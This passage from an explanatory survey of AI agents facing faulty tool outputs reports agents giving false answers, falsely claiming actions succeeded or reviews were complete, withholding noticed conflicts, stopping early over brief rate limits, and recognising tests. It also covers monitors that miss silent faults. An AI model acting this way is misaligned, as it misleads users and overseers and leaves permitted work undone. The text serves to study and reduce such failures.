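Most of the repeated calls had different inputs each time, so a program that looks only for identical calls would miss nearly all of them. But some of these runs may not have been loops, since an agent can have good reasons to call the same tool three times, such as reading three files. The table has no figure for fault-free runs, so it can't show how much of the repetition the faults caused.

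Noticing a fault also didn't guarantee a good decision. Among runs with the same type of fault, agents that treated the result as a problem recovered better than agents that didn't, but the difference could not be distinguished from chance once Kraishan also accounted for the model. Across all types of fault, agents that treated the result as a problem ended in the right state in 55.6% of runs, and the others in 55.7%. This overall comparison is misleading because the faults agents most often overlooked were corrupted values, which seldom changed the final state.

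Zhu and colleagues describe agents on their ToolMaze benchmark that retry a broken tool until they run out of steps. Even with a failure-aware prompt, the nine models recovered from only 38% of permanent faults with an error message, compared with 81% of transient ones. In a quarter of the tasks, the right response to a permanent fault was to stop.

The benchmark also measures wasted effort. If the agent makes c calls after the fault and the shortest successful route needs c*, the recovery cost is

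C = 1 − c*/max(c, c*) if the task succeeds, and C = 1 if it fails

An agent that makes eight calls when four would be enough has a cost of 0.5. The average cost for silent permanent faults exceeded 0.7. The agents weren't necessarily looping, because an agent that immediately gives a wrong final answer also gets a cost of 1. The warning prompt cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's cost for explicit transient faults from 0.49 to 0.23, partly because the model completed more of the tasks.

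An agent that keeps trying can do harm beyond wasting calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it kept trying. During limited internal use, the company saw kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and it paused access to the model.

### Agents that give up too early

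The opposite mistake appears in an experiment from November 2026. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a private installation of GitLab, a platform for software projects. The agent had to read files, look through existing issues, create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the text of the issue and the report, so the task tested whether the agent could carry out the steps.

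Gupta injected five faults: a one-second rate limit, a five-second rate limit, a series of server errors, a false confirmation that verification had run, and a loss of permission halfway through. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, the program could give it one more turn. In one condition, a neutral message told the agent to take another ordinary turn. In the other, the message listed the missing steps, gave advice on retrying, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete."

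The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's completion rate by 8.33 percentage points, from 142 of 216 runs with the neutral message to 124 of 216. In 20 pairs of matching runs, only the agent with the neutral message succeeded, and all 20 involved a rate limit. The advised agents still had six tools available, but they made no further calls and reported that the rate limit had stopped them. None of these limits lasted longer than five seconds.

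The sentence about blocked steps is a likely cause, but Gupta could not separate its effect from that of the rest of the message. Zhu and colleagues' prompt also tells agents when to stop, but it raised success. The wording may explain the difference. Their prompt tells agents to stop only if no available tool or approach can do the step, whereas an agent could easily treat a call that has just hit a rate limit as "blocked".

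Among the other models, GPT-4.1 mini scored the same with and without the advice, and GPT-4.1 scored 1.06 points higher with it. Both results are inconclusive because some runs are missing, and GPT-4.1's true difference could be anywhere from −4.63 to +11.11 points. Newer models can also stop too early. In a separate experiment, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 7.91 points lower with the advice, and all of its losses came during server errors.

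The 216 pairs for GPT-4o mini come from only nine tasks in three families. A statistical test that treats each family as one unit gives p = 0.25, the lowest value possible with three families, so the experiment cannot show that the effect extends to other kinds of task.

An earlier experiment with the same model compared four ways of handling the faults. The table gives the number of fully successful runs.

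| Fault | No extra help | One automatic retry | Extra turn, neutral message | Extra turn, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits (48 runs) | 21 | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| False confirmation (24 runs) | 1 | 3 | 23 | 24 |

For rate limits, a single retry by the program worked as well as another turn for the model. The program had already identified the error as temporary, so the model didn't need to decide whether to stop. A false confirmation is a silent fault. It reported no error, so it didn't trigger a retry. The extra turn helped there because the program kept its own record of what had run and blocked the agent from finishing without a real verification.

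Gupta later revised the advice to tell the agent what had happened to its request, including whether the program had sent it, and what to do next. On six related tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 runs, up from 142 with a neutral message. The gain is between 9.90 and 10.42 percentage points, depending on one run with an unknown outcome. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gained nothing in a similar test, because they already completed every recoverable case with a known outcome.

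These scores don't measure whether an agent stops when it should. An agent that loses permission can't finish its task, and Gupta counts the run as a failure even if the agent stops and reports the problem correctly. ToolMaze counts such a stop as a success. A developer who tunes an agent only on tests like Gupta's may teach it never to stop, even when it can't finish.

### What developers ask of their models

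OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets general rules for how its models should behave, gives instructions inside a tool output no authority by default. This protects against prompt injection, but it doesn't cover whether the agent should believe data such as a stock count.

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should now check with the user if it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. It should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed, and support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. This last rule matters for corrupted outputs because an agent might otherwise take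 an odd value as a sign of a test and go ahead with a purchase.

Mowshowitz points out one change in the other direction. Users can now override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects, which they previously could not do. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants agents to balance filling in missing details on their own with carefully controlling their effects on the world.

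Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, but should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. On long tasks, where waiting for a person can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices easy to reverse. Pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

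This advice fits the rule p > H/L, since a good tool has a low p and a destructive action has a high L. But its two parts can conflict. A reputable inventory API can fail silently, so an agent that waits for clear evidence of a fault would trust the 240. Yet even a 2% chance of error justifies a $5 check before a $10,000 purchase. Written rules also describe only the intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

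## What agents tell users when a tool has failed

The user usually sees only an agent's final message, whether the agent stops or carries on after a fault. That message may be wrong despite clear signs of the fault in the log, and even a correct message may not mention that a fault occurred.

### Four endings

Suppose a warehouse manager asks the agent how many crates are in stock, and the API again returns 240 instead of about 420. The agent could answer in four ways.

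| Ending | Message to the manager |
|---|---|
| Correct, problem disclosed | "About 420 crates. The API says 240, but the ledger and the scale both indicate about 420." |
| Correct, problem not disclosed | "About 420 crates." |
| Admission of failure | "I could not establish the stock, because the API and the ledger disagree." |
| Confident false answer | "240 crates." |

A confident false answer is the worst for the manager, who cannot tell it from a correct one. If the agent admits that the tool failed, the manager loses some time while a worker counts the shelf. If the agent falsely reports "240 crates", the manager sees no reason to have them counted, and so turns down an order or buys crates the warehouse does not need. If the agent answers correctly but does not disclose the failure, this does no harm at first, but nobody learns that the API needs repair.

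An agent that admits a failure can also mislead the user by giving the wrong reason. Sethi and colleagues describe an agent that receives an unreadable bank balance and replies, "I am not able to access account balances." The tool is designed to look up balances, so the user may look for a permission problem that doesn't exist.

### How often agents give a false answer

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. They gave every task an alternative route to the answer, then injected nine kinds of fault, such as a refused permission, a locked database or a result with some of the data missing. A separate model compared the final answers from 2,100 runs with the correct ones.

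We calculated the last column ourselves. It gives the share of answers that were false, excluding runs without an answer.

| Model | Correct | False answer | Honest failure | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |

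Claude Haiku 4.5 found the right answer almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but a user would have much less reason to trust its output. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones.

Kaynar and colleagues call the false answers fabrications, a category that covers any wrong or unsupported value, even one the agent did not make up. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

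### Where the error enters

Missing data led to a false answer in 38.3% of runs, more than any other fault. When the system refused permission to read a file, only 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer and 78.1% ended in an honest failure.

Kaynar and colleagues found that, when a fault was lasting, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because a result with missing data doesn't visibly fail, so it always falls into the low-retry group.

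In 91% of the runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a false answer. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them.

They then varied only the content that the tool returned at the same point in the task. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a misleading partial result, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%). When agents did not reason before each action, the overall rate of false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

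### A second model as monitor

Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agents. Once an error appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed each further step and could send the agent up to five corrections. Before the agent gave its final answer, a program checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in any tool output, and recomputed sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. The monitor then checked that the agent had answered the right question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

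| | Correct | False answer | False answer when data were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Monitor, final checks by program only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The monitor helped least with missing data, the fault that misled agents most. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with missing data, because there was no error message to trigger it. The false total of $32,000 would also pass the recomputation.

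Some of the overall gain may come from a stronger model's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent closest to the monitor in ability, gave 6.9 points fewer false answers but also 5.7 points fewer correct ones. The monitor needed 6.4 model calls per run on average, on top of the agent's 11 steps.

The programmatic checks replaced an earlier design in which the monitor judged whether an answer was fabricated. The monitor in that design made 118 rejections, including 46 of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

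### Claims that an action succeeded

Agents also make false claims about what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service runs by eight model families. A run counted as a false success if the agent told the customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, but the database did not end in the required state. The last column is again our calculation.

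| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 13 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 14 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4 |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may have discouraged the agents from falsely claiming success, but Advani treats it as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain and it also differed from the others in other ways. The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely between models, at 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

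A second set of tasks used older models and everyday apps. Among the failed runs where agents recorded any status, they recorded "success" in 75.8%. The rate was 94.5% for Spotify tasks and 65.2% for Amazon tasks, which usually require an order or a payment.

Language models were poor at catching false claims of success because they took confident wording as evidence that the task had succeeded. When the best model flagged a tenth of the customer-service runs, it found 13% of the false successes. A simple classifier trained on word patterns found 72%, but half of its flags were false alarms, and it needs new examples for each domain.

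Agents misreport their work even when their tools work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within their context. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, it claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model, but when it left files unopened, it falsely claimed a complete review 73.6% of the time.

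### Not noticing and not reporting

An agent may give a false answer because it missed the tool's failure, or because it noticed the failure but didn't mention it. Yang and colleagues found that agents rarely warned users in either case. Among the search and calculation answers that repeated corrupted content, 4.2% included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer-30B, which warned users in about half of such search runs, the figure was 1.5%.

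In many of these runs, the model had noticed something wrong. The two Qwen models' reasoning showed this for calculations. When search answers were false, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available reasoning summaries, yet none of the corresponding answers contained a warning. GPT-5.4 mini mentioned one in only 14.6%, but OpenAI and Google provide summaries instead of the full reasoning, so the conflict may have been left out.

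A model that mentions the conflict may have weighed the two values and wrongly chosen the tool's, so the mention does not prove that the model meant to hide the conflict. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish such a mistake from deliberate concealment.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool outputs | A sign of the fault reached the agent before it answered | The agent may have overlooked it |
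| Reasoning text | The model considered a conflict | It may have resolved the conflict wrongly |
| Later calls | The agent checked again after the faulty output | Agents repeat calls for other reasons |
| The same task with and without pressure | Reports become less honest although the evidence is the same | Pressure may also make the agent less careful |
| Internal activations | The model's state differs after a corrupted output | The difference may reflect traces of the corruption |

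The benchmark *AgentDecept* (2026) checks each report against what the agent had seen and done up to that point, and includes matched versions of its tasks without the added pressure. *DecepEval* (2026), also a benchmark, runs each task in two versions that differ only in a passage meant to induce deception. In one task, the agent has to revoke a leaked password or key and confirm that this worked. If it can't confirm this, it can always respond honestly by reporting the access failure and the true status.

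In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), an agent cannot open the file it needs but finds one with a similar name beside it. If the agent uses the second file and presents its content as coming from the first, the failed attempt in the log makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation.

The right remedy depends on why the tool failed. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. False answers after a refused permission fell from 15% to 6%, but when data was missing, they went from 38% to 40%. An agent can report missing data only if it notices that the data is missing.

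Sethi and colleagues had more success when they required Gemini 2.5 Flash to begin its answer with a status line, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". This reduced the share of invented or repeated values and false excuses from 14.1% to 0.9%. A program can read the line and hold back any answer marked as failed.

The faults in this test were fairly easy to spot, such as "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" in place of a value. A wrong but plausible count, such as 240, would probably get an "OK". The test also included no usable outputs, so it doesn't measure how often the line would make a model reject good data.

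### What developers test before release

Developers publish some of their own tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes to see whether the model would admit that it could not finish. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) that the model sometimes misstated the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected.

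More recent cards also cover false claims about finished work. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding. They also quote Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from sub-agents without checking them. A warehouse agent that did this would report a sub-agent's count of 240 as its own finding.

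In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models. The model more often followed system prompt instructions to say things it knew were false. Better tools would not prevent this kind of misreporting, because the model already knows the statement is false.

Good results in such tests don't guarantee that an agent will report failures honestly in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. One reason is that models can recognise a test, and a tool that breaks at a convenient moment may reveal it. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says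 little about how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### What a useful report contains

A useful report gives the conflicting values and their sources, what the agent checked, and what remains uncertain. If the agent has already acted on a false value, the report should say so. For the warehouse, it could read:

- **Answer:** About 420 crates, enough for the order of 300.
- **Conflict:** The inventory API returned 240 at 10:05. The ledger shows 420, and the scale reads 8,360 kg, which is 418 crates at 20 kg each.
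- **Checks:** A second API call and a search by product name also returned 240.
- **Uncertain:** Nobody has counted the shelf today, and the cause of the API's error is unknown.
- **Actions:** The agent ordered 60 crates on the basis of the API's count. The order is on hold and has not gone to the supplier.

The manager can use the sources to decide whom to call and whether the evidence is good enough for this order. The list of checks saves a worker from repeating them, and the fourth line shows which further check would help most.

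The program that runs the agent should fill in the values, times and calls from its own log. The model can then explain what the conflict means for the order.

The agent's report should leave out differences that are within normal variation and can't affect the decision, such as the two-crate gap between the ledger and the scale. This keeps warnings rare enough that users read them.
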